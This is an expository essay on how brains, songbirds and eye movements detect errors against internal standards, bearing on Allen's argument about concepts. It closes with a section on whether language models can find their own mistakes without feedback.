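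The brain sometimes stops an error in time. Recordings from the thumbs show that a correct keypress may follow a twitch in the wrong thumb that was too weak to press its key. These partial errors also produce an error-related negativity (ERN), usually smaller than the one after a full error.

Feedback may add little when people have already noticed their error. In an experiment reported in *Internal and external information in error processing*, wrong keypresses produced a clear error-related negativity (ERN), but brain activity when the feedback arrived did not differ significantly between correct and wrong responses. We would expect this if people already knew how they had done.

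### Comparing the response with the intended one

The oldest explanation of the ERN is close to Allen's reasoning. *A perspective on neural and cognitive mechanisms of error commission* calls it the mismatch hypothesis. Suppose a person should press the right-hand key for a blue light but presses the left-hand key. On this account:

1. The motor system issues the command to press left and sends a copy of it to a comparator.
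2. The brain finishes working out that a blue light calls for a right-hand press.
3. The comparator finds that the two responses differ.
4. The mismatch produces the ERN and may lead the person to stop or correct the movement.

This explains why the woman without sensation had an ERN, since a copy of a motor command does not have to travel through the nerves in her hand. It also explains how people can know which key they should have pressed.

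The comparator uses an internal standard, the response that the person should have made. The brain worked out this standard during the trial from the light, using a stored rule about which colour goes with which hand. The rule is independent of what the person is perceiving, but she needs it to respond at all, and it concerns what the experimenter wants her to do with blue lights, not what blue lights are like. So the account gives Allen a comparison with something internal, but less clearly a detached representation of the world.

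One objection to this account is that if the brain can work out the right response, it should have made that response in the first place. The usual answer is that it worked out the right response too late. *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers* notes that critics have also called the account computationally implausible and objected that an ERN sometimes appears without an error. A smaller wave of the same kind does follow correct responses. A defender could reply that the mismatch is a matter of degree, since correct responses may differ from the intended ones in force or timing.

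Vidal and colleagues report that when people have to respond before a deadline, correct responses that come too late produce a larger ERN than those that come in time, and the ERN grows with the delay. They suggest that the monitoring system has access to an internal clock. If so, people must compare their response time with a remembered deadline, much as they compare an interval they have produced with a remembered target. The remembered deadline is a stored standard, although it represents only a duration.

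### Conflict between two responses

Yeung and colleagues proposed a mechanism that doesn't require the comparison. In their task, a person presses one key if the middle of three letters is H and another if it is S. The outer letters may match the middle one, as in HHH, or differ from it, as in SHS. Their computer model has one unit for each key. The letters excite the units, the units inhibit each other, and the first unit to reach a threshold triggers its keypress. Random noise sometimes pushes the wrong unit over the threshold before the model has finished processing the letters. But the processing continues after the keypress, and the correct unit's activation catches up with the wrong unit's.

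Conflict is the product of the two units' activity,

conflict = *a*(wrong) × *a*(right),

multiplied by a constant that reflects how strongly they inhibit each other. A unit that has been pushed below zero counts as zero. The following numbers are invented and leave out the constant. In the last column, the person has pressed the right key, and the wrong response dies away.

| Time after keypress | Wrong response, after an error | Right response, after an error | Conflict after an error | Conflict after a correct keypress |
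|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 40 ms | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 80 ms | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 120 ms | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 160 ms | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

At the keypress, conflict is the same for errors and correct responses. After an error, it more than triples as the correct response becomes more active, then disappears as the wrong one fades. A detector that reacts to any conflict above 0.1 after a keypress would detect this error within 40 milliseconds. In Yeung and colleagues' own simulation, the difference in conflict between errors and correct responses peaked after 80 milliseconds, close to the timing of the real ERN.

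The detector works because conflict after a response usually means that a better-supported response has arrived late. It does not use the right answer, and the product does not show which response was right, since 0.4 × 0.5 equals 0.5 × 0.4. The model needs stored connections between letters and keys to choose a response, but the detector does not use them again. This is a counterexample to the first step of Allen's argument, unless multiplying two responses counts as a comparison, and even then the detector uses no information about letters. Yeung and colleagues calculated that such a detector could be about as reliable as the people in earlier experiments.

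The account also explains a result that critics had used against it. People have a larger ERN after errors on displays like HHH than on displays like SHS, although mixed letters would seem to cause more conflict. In the model, all three letters in HHH support the right response, so that response becomes active faster after an error and overlaps more with the wrong one.

On correct trials, the model predicts conflict before the keypress, while the outer letters are still exciting the wrong unit. Yeung and colleagues tested this with EEG recordings from 16 people. They found an earlier negative wave, the N2, which was larger for mixed displays and seemed to come from the same part of the brain as the ERN. The N2 peaked 88 milliseconds before the response and the ERN 56 milliseconds after it. The model produced exactly the same 144-millisecond gap without being adjusted to fit it. People with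 a larger ERN also tended to show a larger difference in the N2 between mixed and matching displays. The model was less accurate about the relative sizes of the two waves, and it made both last too long.

The small wave after correct responses is harder to explain with the model. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* points out that conflict should peak before a correct response, but the wave comes after it. Late responses are also hard to explain, because someone who presses the right key after the deadline may not have been tempted by the wrong one. Yeung and colleagues did not model how people evaluate the timing of their responses.

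Pfister and colleagues found another difficulty for the conflict model by measuring how long people held down the key. Wrong keypresses lasted 120 milliseconds on average and correct ones 142, which suggests that people were cutting their errors short. The ERN was larger and peaked earlier when the wrong keypress was brief. They then separated brain activity linked to pressing the key from activity linked to releasing it, and found part of the ERN in each. When they simulated the task with a version of the model, conflict accounted for the part linked to pressing but showed no systematic pattern at the release.

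They conclude that part of the ERN reflects the cancellation of a wrong movement. Conflict could still be the signal that triggers the cancellation. But their conclusion means researchers cannot treat the whole wave as a measure of error detection, since some of it may reflect what the brain does about the error.

### Evidence that keeps arriving after the choice

Rabbitt explained fast corrections by comparing a decision to a committee vote, where the votes are bits of information from the signal that take different amounts of time to affect the decision. Suppose a person responds as soon as one key leads by three votes. If the first three votes are for the left key, she presses left. If eight of the next ten are for the right key, right then leads by eight to five, and she can correct herself.

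The model of the rats waiting for water stopped counting evidence at the moment of choice, so its confidence in the chosen port could never fall below one half. If the count continues after the choice, confidence can fall below one half, and a person can come to think, without any feedback, that she was probably wrong.

*Error awareness as evidence accumulation* compares this idea with the conflict account. Both assume that the brain keeps processing the signal after an error and that the right response eventually overtakes the wrong one. In a version of this idea called response monitoring, the brain detects the error when a second response reaches its threshold, whereas in the conflict account it does so when two responses are active at once, which can happen even if the second never reaches its threshold.

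In 1981, Rabbitt and a colleague tested whether corrections depend on continued processing by showing the signals for different lengths of time. People corrected more of their errors when the signals lasted longer. They caught fewer when processing was interrupted. The young adults who had caught 79 per cent of their errors caught 56 per cent when the next signal appeared 150 milliseconds after an error, even though they had been told to ignore that signal. As *Metacognition in human decision-making* notes, this suggests that people use the same mechanisms to check their responses as to choose them.

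Eye movements show a similar pattern. In the antisaccade task, people have to look away from a light that suddenly appears to one side. They often glance at the light first and then quickly look the other way. *LATER models of neural decision behavior in choice tasks* suggests that this could happen if the brain prepares both movements at once and continues preparing the slower one after the faster one has won.

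One objection to the second step of Allen's argument is that after an animal responds, it may still be processing what it saw beforehand. These results support that objection. In Pfister and colleagues' task, the letter disappeared when the person pressed a key, so people who noticed an error could no longer see the letter, but they were still processing what they had just seen. To notice the error, they needed a lingering record of the letter and a rule for responding, but no separate knowledge of letters to check their first impression against.

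These experiments also cover only the kind of error that a little more time would have prevented. Someone who misremembers the instructions and thinks H goes with the left key will confidently press that key every time. The correct response will not emerge afterward, because her brain treats the wrong one as correct. None of the three mechanisms would detect her error, just as a person whose remembered target has drifted cannot tell that her timing has drifted with it.

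### Typists whose screens were secretly altered

Typing provides a better example of a stored standard, because a skilled typist knows how to type thousands of words. According to *What is left after an error?*, skilled typists can detect, identify and correct their errors without seeing their hands or the text. They can still feel their fingers move, but this would not reveal an error unless they also knew which movements the word required.

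In 2010, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump made what typists saw on the screen sometimes differ from what they had typed. A computer corrected some of their errors before they appeared and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* describes the results. When asked, typists accepted blame for the inserted errors and did not report the errors the computer had corrected. Their fingers slowed after their own errors, including the corrected ones, but not after the inserted ones.

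The typists' reports therefore matched the screen, while the timing of their keystrokes depended on what they had actually typed. They slowed after their own errors even when the screen showed the correct text, and did not slow when it showed an error they hadn't made, so the slowing cannot be a reaction to the text. Surprise may explain slowing in other experiments, because people often pause after anything rare, but here an unexpected mistake on the screen should also have been surprising, and the typists did not slow after one.

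Logan suggested to Science News that a lower system corrects errors while a higher one assigns credit and blame. An experimenter who relied on verbal reports would conclude that these typists had detected errors they did not make and missed errors they did make. Here the reports mostly reflect how people interpret external evidence, although such reports are often regarded as the best evidence of what a person has noticed.

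The slowing shows that something in the typist distinguishes right keystrokes from wrong ones without using the screen, but it does not show how. Her brain might compare each keystroke with a stored sequence of movements, or a late signal to press the right key might conflict with the keystroke she has just made. Either way, she must have stored information about how to type the word, but perhaps only as a sequence of movements. A person can type "receive" correctly without using any knowledge that would let her spell it aloud, so what she has stored may be much more limited than the concept Allen had in mind.

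Slowing down after an error also doesn't necessarily mean that the typist has learned anything. Vidal and colleagues explain that in laboratory tasks people are slower for one or two trials after an error but not always more accurate. They tend to do worse than usual if the next signal comes soon, as though the error had distracted them, and better if it comes later. Only the improvement resembles Allen's third condition, and it looks more like temporary caution than a better ability to tell one signal from another.

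### Whether error signals require awareness

Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2001) used the antisaccade task because people often fail to notice that they have glanced at the light. Participants pressed a key whenever they thought they had looked the wrong way. The ERN was about as large after errors they missed as after errors they reported, but a later positive wave, the error positivity, was larger after reported errors. Vidal and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the ERN does not depend on whether people are aware of their errors, though they say this may not hold for errors of perception.

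Lucie Charles and colleagues (2013) obtained a different result by making the stimulus hard to see. They flashed a digit, followed it with a visual mask, and asked people to judge quickly whether it was larger or smaller than five. People then said whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought they had made an error. The ERN appeared only when people reported seeing the digit, and it increased abruptly at that point rather than growing gradually as the digit became easier to see. Yet when people said they had seen nothing, and no ERN appeared, they could still judge better than chance whether they had made an error.

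Charles and colleagues proposed that people evaluate individual responses consciously, while a separate, unconscious process estimates how likely they are to be right. This estimate would be a confidence signal and would not need to include the right answer.

In 2014, Charles and two colleagues used recordings of electrical and magnetic brain activity to test a version of the comparison account. They trained decoders to identify which key a person had pressed and which key she should have pressed, which differ on errors. They could decode the pressed key whether or not the person had seen the digit, but they could decode the required key only if she had seen it. They could also tell correct responses from errors only on trials with a visible digit. This is some of the best evidence that the brain represents both responses a comparator would need. But decoding cannot show that the brain compares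 them, and the conflict model also has both responses active after an error.

The two sets of experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because people were unaware of different things. Someone doing the antisaccade task sees the light clearly but doesn't notice her own brief glance, so her brain can still work out where she should have looked. Someone who cannot see a masked digit may have too little information to work out the right response, which would leave no right response to conflict with the wrong one. The ERN could then be missing because information about the digit was weak, not because the person was unaware of it. The abrupt increase counts somewhat against this explanation, but a strong enough signal might both make a digit visible and activate the right response.

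Unreported errors are also not necessarily unconscious, because a person may have a faint sense that something went wrong but not consider it strong enough to report. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* found that typists failed to report 23 per cent of 2,023 successful attempts to correct an error, but only 11 per cent of 1,835 unsuccessful ones. The paper interprets the unreported attempts as unconscious, but some typists may have noticed an error briefly and forgotten it once they had fixed it. That would help explain why they reported a smaller share of the successful attempts.

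A creature's ability to detect its own errors does not show that it is conscious. People can judge better than chance whether they were wrong about a digit they say they did not see, and typists slow down after errors they deny making. These findings are a problem for using error correction as a sign of consciousness in animals, as Perlis did with his raccoon. They matter less for Allen's argument, which concerns representation and does not require the animal to be aware of its mistake.

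### Neurons that respond to errors

EEG records the combined activity of many cells. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, which lets researchers record from single neurons while the patients do a task. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* (Fu, Sajad and colleagues, 2023) compares these recordings with similar ones from macaques. The human tasks include the Stroop task, in which the word "red" may appear in green and the patient must respond to the colour. Macaques often do a stop-signal task, in which they prepare to look at a target but must cancel the movement if a second signal appears.

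In both species, some neurons in the **medial frontal cortex**, the inner surface of the frontal lobes and nearby areas, change their activity most about 100 milliseconds after an error, before any feedback or reward. The timing of this change follows the movement, not anything the subject sees. In humans, most of these neurons fire more after errors. The rest fire more after correct responses, and make up 40 per cent of the error-related neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area and 26 per cent in the midcingulate cortex. The signal appears about 30 milliseconds earlier in the pre-supplementary motor area than in the midcingulate cortex. Error-related neurons respond more strongly when the ERN recorded inside a patient's brain is larger, but other neurons nearby do not.

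These recordings are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the conflict account. In the model, a single unit responds to conflict both before a correct response and after an error. In people, different neurons respond to errors and to conflict before a response. In macaques doing the stop-signal task, researchers have not found neurons that respond to conflict before a response. The brain might still detect errors through conflict, but it would need a separate set of neurons for conflict that arises after a response.

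In one eye-movement area of the macaque frontal lobe, the neurons that respond to errors are different from those that respond to gaining or losing rewards. This suggests that the error signals there don't just reflect the fact that no reward is coming. Error and reward neurons are less clearly separated in the midcingulate cortex, where many error neurons also respond when an expected reward fails to arrive.

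Fu and colleagues favour a version of the comparison account. They propose that one set of signals represents the action the brain has chosen and another predicts the action that would serve the current goal. Neurons that fire after errors would respond to a mismatch between them, and neurons that fire after correct responses would respond to a match. They cite evidence from patients with damage to parts of the thalamus, a deep brain structure that could relay the signals representing the chosen action. These patients had no ERN and were worse at detecting their errors.

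The predicted action in this proposal may be fairly abstract. Some neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area indicate whether a person is about to answer yes or no, whether she answers with a button or an eye movement. A standard of this kind would represent what the person should do in the current task without being tied to particular muscles, and she could work it out from a picture she had just seen.

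Most of this evidence is correlational, and damage to the thalamus could disturb more than one signal. Fu and colleagues therefore want researchers to briefly silence the relevant parts of the thalamus while recording from error neurons. If the neurons stopped distinguishing errors from correct responses, they would probably depend on the signal about the chosen action. To test whether they also depend on a representation of the right action, an experimenter would have to change that representation without changing the signal about the chosen action.

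## Stored targets in birdsong and eye movements

When someone presses the wrong key, their brain works out the right response within a fraction of a second of producing the wrong one, so an experimenter can hardly alter one response without disturbing the other. But a young songbird stores the song it will copy weeks before it can sing it, so researchers can interfere with the stored song at one age and with the bird's hearing of its own voice at another.

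A bird that grows up with a poor song may have memorised its model badly, or it may have memorised it well but been unable to hear how far its own singing fell short. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experimenter can separately remove or alter the memory and the bird's hearing of its own song.

### A song the bird remembers but cannot match

A male zebra finch usually memorises an adult tutor's song by about 35 days of age, when he can do little more than babble. His own song settles at around 90 days. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) describes six young males that were taken out of their colony at about 47 days and recorded from day 61 to day 100. The birds kept refining their songs without a tutor to listen to. Since finches copy the song of a particular adult, they must rely on a memory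 of that song during these weeks.

White-crowned sparrows memorise song early in life, well before they start to imitate it. In 1965 the biologist Masakazu Konishi reported that this memory is not enough for a bird that cannot hear itself. He deafened young sparrows that had heard adult song but had not yet begun to sing, and they never sang normally. *Visually-guided compensation of deafening-induced song deterioration* describes the same outcome for deaf young songbirds in general.

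Deafening prevents a bird from hearing its own song. It should leave the bird's memory of the tutor's song intact, though nobody can confirm this by playing the song to a deaf bird. If the memory survives, the bird still knows how its song should sound but can't hear whether it matches.

Konishi's result shows that a bird must hear itself, but not that it compares what it hears with a stored song. *Familial bias and auditory feedback regulation of vocal babbling patterns* reports that when five finches were deafened within three days of their first babbling, their syllables immediately became shorter. Birds at that stage are hardly imitating anyone, so hearing may also affect the voice in ways unrelated to a tutor.

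Interventions on the memory itself are more informative. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* reports that cutting a pathway into HVC, a song-control area, before a finch has learned its tutor's song by ear makes the finch copy the song badly. Cutting it afterwards doesn't affect copying. The finch apparently needs this pathway to acquire the memory but not to use it.

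Another experiment gave birds a target they would not otherwise have stored. Young finches normally copy the song of a live adult but not one played through a loudspeaker. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* describes how researchers played a song through a speaker while using light to activate a dopamine pathway to HVC. The birds learned the recorded song, and drugs that block dopamine weakened the effect.

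Neither experiment replaces one stored song with another while the bird is practising, which would be a stronger test of whether the bird uses the stored song as its standard. An experimenter could try this by giving a finch a second tutor and recording how the finch reacts to its own syllables before and after the change.

### Neurons that respond to a spoiled syllable

Researchers can also change what the bird hears without altering its stored song. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues did this with 26 zebra finches in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016). A computer detected when a bird sang a chosen syllable and played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over it, on average in 44 per cent of renditions. The snippet was as loud as normal song and had a similar mix of frequencies. The birds heard mistakes they had not made, much as the typists saw errors on their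 screens that they had not made.

The researchers recorded from 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons. In mammals, these neurons fire faster when a reward is better than expected and slower when it is worse. In the finches, 17 of the recorded neurons responded to the quality of the song. Their firing fell by 75 per cent on average, beginning about 58 milliseconds after the distortion started. When the computer left the syllable alone, the same neurons fired 77 per cent faster just after the distortion would have come. The researchers could trace connections from 14 of the 125 neurons to Area X, a region that finches need for learning song, and 13 of those 14 showed this pattern.

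To test whether the birds simply disliked the noise, the researchers played each silent bird clean and distorted recordings of its own song. The neurons responded to both in the same way, so the distortion mattered only when it seemed to be part of the bird's own performance. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, had found the same restriction in an auditory area that projects to the dopamine neurons. Damage to that area impaired song learning.

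### The target and the expected quality

A dopamine neuron might respond to the gap between a syllable and the stored song. Alternatively, it might respond to the gap between how good the syllable was and how good the bird expected it to be. Let *q* be the quality of a rendition, meaning its closeness to the target, and *V* the quality the bird expects. In the second case, the signal is a **prediction error**,

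*δ* = *q* − *V*,

and after each rendition the bird moves *V* a small step towards *q*. The expectation thus becomes a running average of recent performance.

Gadagkar and colleagues tested this in ten birds by distorting one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth. Suppose a clean syllable has a quality of 1 and a distorted one 0. The expected quality is then about 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.8 for the second. The table compares the prediction errors these values imply with the measured average changes in firing.

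| | Syllable distorted half the time | Syllable distorted a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, clean rendition | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Measured change in firing | +67% | +22% |
| Prediction error, distorted rendition | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Measured change in firing | −59% | −63% |

The increases fit well, because a comparison with the song target alone would give the same result for every clean rendition, however often the computer had distorted that syllable before. The decreases fit badly, because the rarer distortion should have had a clearly larger effect. The researchers point out that dopamine neurons in reward experiments also distinguish weakly between large and small disappointments. Firing cannot drop below zero, which may compress the differences, but the average drop was about 60 per cent, which leaves some room for larger drops.

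The dopamine signal therefore reflects a learned prediction, but the bird still needs a song target. Whether a student is pleased with a score of 70 depends on the score they expected, but someone needed an answer key to mark the exam. Similarly, something in the bird must determine that a clean syllable is better than a distorted one. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes finches as comparing their songs with both the template (the stored song) and a prediction based on recent practice.

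These finches had already learned to sing, so they could have judged their singing against their own usual song rather than the tutor's, and the two would have been much alike. Recordings from young birds are more useful for telling the two standards apart, because a young bird's usual song still differs considerably from the one it is trying to sing.

### Recordings from birds still learning

Kasdin and colleagues measured dopamine release in Area X, using a protein that fluoresces in the presence of dopamine, as six young finches practised a total of 25 syllables. They described each rendition with 124 acoustic measurements, calculated its distance from the bird's eventual adult version of the syllable, and compared that distance with the average for the previous 11 renditions. In the original analysis, dopamine rose after unusually close renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after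 unusually distant ones for all 25. It increased with the quality of the current rendition and decreased with the quality of earlier ones, as a prediction error should.

In a later author correction, the researchers report that a file conversion had clipped 15.9 per cent of the audio data. They repeated their analyses with the original recordings and say that their conclusions still hold.

These results may be circular, because the researchers measured quality by what each bird ended up singing, not by what its tutor sang. They also found that songs later moved in the direction associated with high dopamine. If dopamine reinforces whichever renditions it follows, the adult song will resemble those renditions even if the tutor's song plays no part. However, when a young bird was adding an acoustic element present in its tutor's syllable, dopamine was higher after renditions that contained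 the element. This connects the signal to the tutor, though it is a smaller part of the evidence.

Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, independently found that dopamine in young finches follows the quality of each rendition of the song. They also found that signals from a song-control area raise dopamine during singing through another chemical, acetylcholine, which did not follow song quality. Young birds need both chemicals to learn.

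Dopamine probably has other roles. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* suggests that it affects effort and the choice of a correction. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026) reports that dopamine in adults peaks as a bird begins its song motif, the sequence of syllables it repeats. Such a peak could not by itself produce the results of Kasdin and colleagues, because they subtracted the average response to each syllable before comparing good renditions with bad ones.

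Interventions on the learning circuit can show that activity there changes the song, while recordings alone cannot show that these signals do. *A synaptic locus of song learning* (Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the connections into the basal ganglia that drive rapid changes in young finches' songs. Briefly increasing activity in the basal ganglia made the birds learn faster for a short time and changed their songs lastingly. But this intervention acts on learning, after the brain has compared the performance with the stored song. Kasdin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the brain encodes the stored song or makes this comparison.

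The finch uses its stored standard weeks after it last heard its tutor, so the standard is detached from current perception. It may also count as detached under Gärdenfors's stricter definition, unless the bird's own singing cues the memory. Detecting an error still depends on current perception, because a young bird has to hear itself to do that.

### Partial correction without hearing

Adult birds depend less immediately on hearing. *Neural circuit-wide analysis of changes to gene expression during deafening-induced birdsong destabilization* describes how the songs of adult Bengalese finches deteriorate gradually after deafening. In *Daily singing of adult songbirds functions to maintain song performance*, researchers prevented adult birds from singing, which altered their songs. Once the birds could sing again, their songs mostly recovered within a week, and recovery was substantial even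 without auditory feedback. Deaf birds cannot have been comparing the sound of their songs with a target, so the exercise may simply have restored the way they produced the song.

*Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird* reports a result that is harder to explain by exercise. The researchers used reinforcement to shift the pitch of one syllable in adult zebra finches, then withdrew the reinforcement and muted or deafened the birds. The birds moved back towards their original pitch by about one standard deviation of their recent practice, but did not fully recover it. They moved back only if they had earlier received sensory feedback that revealed the mismatch.

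That condition suggests that the pitch does not just drift back to an old habit, since a habit should not depend on whether the bird had perceived the change. The birds seem to have kept information about the mismatch and used it to plan a correction without further practice. Because they detected the mismatch by perceiving it, this is evidence only that they can correct an error from memory.

### Eye movements without a view of the target

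A bird can hear one syllable before it sings the next, but a **saccade**, the quick jump the eyes make from one point to another, is usually over too soon for vision to correct it on the way. The brain may instead rely on an **efference copy**, an internal copy of the command it sent to the eye muscles. The comparison account of human errors uses such a copy to explain how people can register a wrong keypress before they feel it. For eye movements, the theory adds a **forward model**, a process that predicts from the copied command where the eyes will land.

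Suppose a target is 10 degrees to the right and the brain sends a command that should move the eyes 9 degrees. If *T* is the remembered position of the target and *p* the predicted position of the eyes, the remaining error is

*T* − *p* = 10 − 9 = 1 degree,

and the brain can order a second saccade of 1 degree without waiting to see where the eyes have landed.

In *No Evidence for a Saccadic Range Effect*, people made a small second saccade after 56 per cent of saccades to visible targets, and more often when the target was further away. According to *Error Correcting Mechanisms during Antisaccades*, second saccades typically cover about a tenth of the distance of the first and follow it by 100 to 250 milliseconds. When the target is visible, people may see that they have missed. This is harder in the antisaccade task, because people must look towards an empty spot. Their second saccades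 still reduced the error significantly, though not completely, so researchers have suggested that an efference copy guides them. But people in a lit room may use other visible objects as landmarks.

*Persistence of Covert but Not Overt Corrective Saccades in Darkness* describes two patients who had lost balance function in the inner ear, one on one side and the other on both. In a standard test, an examiner turns the patient's head sharply while the patient tries to keep looking at one point. The inner ear normally triggers an eye movement that cancels the turn. In these patients that reflex was weak, so their eyes moved off the point and they needed corrective saccades to bring them back. They made some of these saccades during the turn and others after it. In complete darkness, with no visible landmarks, the later saccades disappeared, but those during the turn remained.

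The corrections that survived cannot have depended on seeing an error. They don't clearly support a forward model either, because the examiner moved the patient's head, so the patient's brain had no command for that movement to copy. The patients may have used sensations from the neck, whatever balance signals they had left, or a learned reaction to being turned. The report covers only two patients, which is enough to suggest a hypothesis but too few to establish one.

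A better test would be to flash a target in a dark room and switch it off before the eyes moved. If the size and direction of the second saccade matched the error of the first, vision could not explain the correction. But the person might still sense the position of her eyes through stretch receptors in the eye muscles.

An efference copy also cannot reveal every error. Suppose the command is for 9 degrees but a tired muscle moves the eyes only 7. The forward model still predicts 9, so the brain commands 1 more degree and leaves the eyes about 2 degrees short. The slow clock in the timing experiments had the same limitation.

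### What the stored song and the predicted position stand for

The stored song arguably represents something in the world, since it preserves information about sounds that a particular adult made. Yanagihara and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016), in *Auditory experience-dependent cortical circuit shaping for memory formation in bird song learning*, found that some neurons in a higher auditory area of young finches became selective for the tutor's song after the birds heard it. *Tracing development of song memory with fMRI in zebra finches* reports that inactivating or damaging this area impairs song learning and weakens the birds' preference for the tutor's song. The bird may therefore use the same memory to check its own singing and to recognise its tutor, although the damage might also disturb hearing more generally.

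When the bird practises, however, it uses the stored song as a goal. A map that does not match a house is wrong, but when a house does not match the architect's plan, the builder has made a mistake, even if the map and the plan contain the same lines. A finch that sings a syllable too low has made an error like the builder's. Allen's second condition concerns a different kind of error, in which an animal takes a non-X for an X.

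Even if the finch sorts its own renditions into good and bad, Allen's conditions would require it to detect mistakes in that sorting. The distorted-feedback experiment caused such mistakes by making properly sung syllables register as bad ones, and nothing in the results suggests that the birds noticed.

The predicted eye position represents the animal's own body, and it can be false, as it is when a muscle is tired, so it does more than a stored set point. The remembered position of the target is the part of this comparison that represents the outside world. This memory is detached from current perception once the light has gone out, but it records only one place, and the brain may need it for less than a second.

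Few philosophers would call either of these stored targets a concept, because neither represents a category. The finch's target is a single song, which the finch could copy perfectly without grasping what makes something a song. To show that it has a concept in Allen's sense, the finch would have to do something like classify an unfamiliar tune as zebra finch song and then realise, after the singing had stopped, that it had been wrong.

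## Language models asked to find their own mistakes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, like the ones behind chatbots. Whatever it writes stays in its input, whereas a finch's syllable is gone once the bird has sung it. If a user asks a model to check its last answer, it will often apologise and give a different one. The apology does not by itself show that the model detected an error, because a model can arrive at it in several ways, some of which require no standard to compare the answer with.

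### How a model re-reads its own text

A model writes in **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, then adds one of them to the end. Some systems always add the most probable token, while others choose partly at random and so sometimes add a less probable one.

To calculate the probabilities, the model forms an internal state for each token, a long list of numbers that it refines over many layers. The state at one token can draw on the states at earlier tokens but not later ones. The software usually keeps the earlier states to avoid recalculating them. A result the model worked out while processing a question can therefore affect what it writes much later, even if it never wrote that result down.

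Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues found in earlier work, described in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), that a model forms an estimate of its confidence at the line break just after its answer. The model's state at that point can depend on the question and the answer, but not on a later request to rate the answer. When the request comes, the model uses the estimate it has already formed.

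These states depend only on the text and on the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, so the same text will produce the same states again. This means the states are not a separate memory in addition to the text. An experimenter who deletes the text normally deletes the states too.

### What the model can and cannot perceive

A text-only model's input is its closest equivalent to current perception. When a model checks its answer to 17 × 24, the input contains the question and the faulty answer but not the right answer, so the model is like the typist who writes from memory. Nothing in an ordinary conversation corresponds to the cook who realises on the bus that she used sugar, because a model that lost the text would usually also lose everything it had worked out from it.

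For a language model, "without current perception" can usually mean only that the right answer is not in the input. This condition is weaker than Allen's, and it is weakest in arithmetic, because the model can work out 17 × 24 again from the input, much as a walker can look at the tree stump again. The model can't work out the capital of Mongolia from the question, so it must rely on what it learned in training.

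Whether a model receives external feedback is separate from whether the right answer is in its context. If a user replies that 418 is wrong, the model has feedback, but the right answer may still be missing from the context. A model might also write "340 + 68 = 408" in its working and then answer 418, in which case the right answer is in the context even though no one has given feedback. A request to check can also convey feedback unintentionally, for example if the user makes it only after mistakes.

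### Four ways to get from 418 to 408

Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 = 418, and then adds, "Wait, that should be 408."

The model may have used a state that it formed before answering. By the time it reached the equals sign, it might have given 408 a probability of 70 per cent and 418 a probability of 20 per cent, and then 418 was chosen at random. The earlier state would still favour 408, and the mismatch could lead to the correction. That state would be an internal standard, like the intended response in the comparator account of human errors. But this would only catch slips, because if the model's best guess was 418, the earlier state would match the mistake.

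The model may instead have solved the problem again, by working out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which add up to 408. An internal standard can be generated as well as stored, so this new 408 counts as one even though it did not exist when the model made its mistake. But it is weaker evidence for Allen. The model could have recalculated without first detecting an error, and the question was still in its input. If it wrote out its working, it ended up comparing two numbers that were both in the text. Only its ability to multiply was independent of the input, and it had already used that ability to produce 418. The disagreement between 408 and 418 also doesn't show which answer is wrong.

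A third possibility is that the model gave 418 a low probability and treated that as a confidence signal, which doesn't require having the right answer. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bertolazzi and others in which small models detected arithmetic errors by matching digits in the text. Such matching could catch a final answer of 418 below working that ended in 408, but the standard would then be in the input. A model could also use the rule that the digits of any multiple of 24 add up to a multiple of three. The digits of 418 add up to 13, so it must be wrong. This rule is an internal standard, but like the check on a credit card number, it contains no information about the particular answer.

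Finally, the correction may have begun as a learned phrase. If "Wait" often follows an answer in a model's training text, the model will sometimes write it whether or not the answer is wrong. After "Wait, that should be", the most likely continuation is a different number. The model isn't comparing its answer with a standard, so the same habit could change a correct 408 into 418. The phrase can also prompt the model to calculate again, in which case it detects the error only after writing that there is one.

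### Early tests of review without feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested models that are now long out of date. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, up to twice, with no outside information about whether it was right. They call this **intrinsic self-correction**.

Accuracy mostly fell when the models reviewed their own answers. On 1,319 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9 to 74.7 per cent after two rounds of review. On a sample of 200 of those problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after a single round.

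Earlier researchers had reported improvements, but they used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This external feedback helps even a model that cannot judge its own work. With it, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent on the common-sense questions, which have five options each. Someone who started at 75.8 per cent and guessed among the remaining options each time they learned they were wrong would reach about 88 per cent after two rounds.

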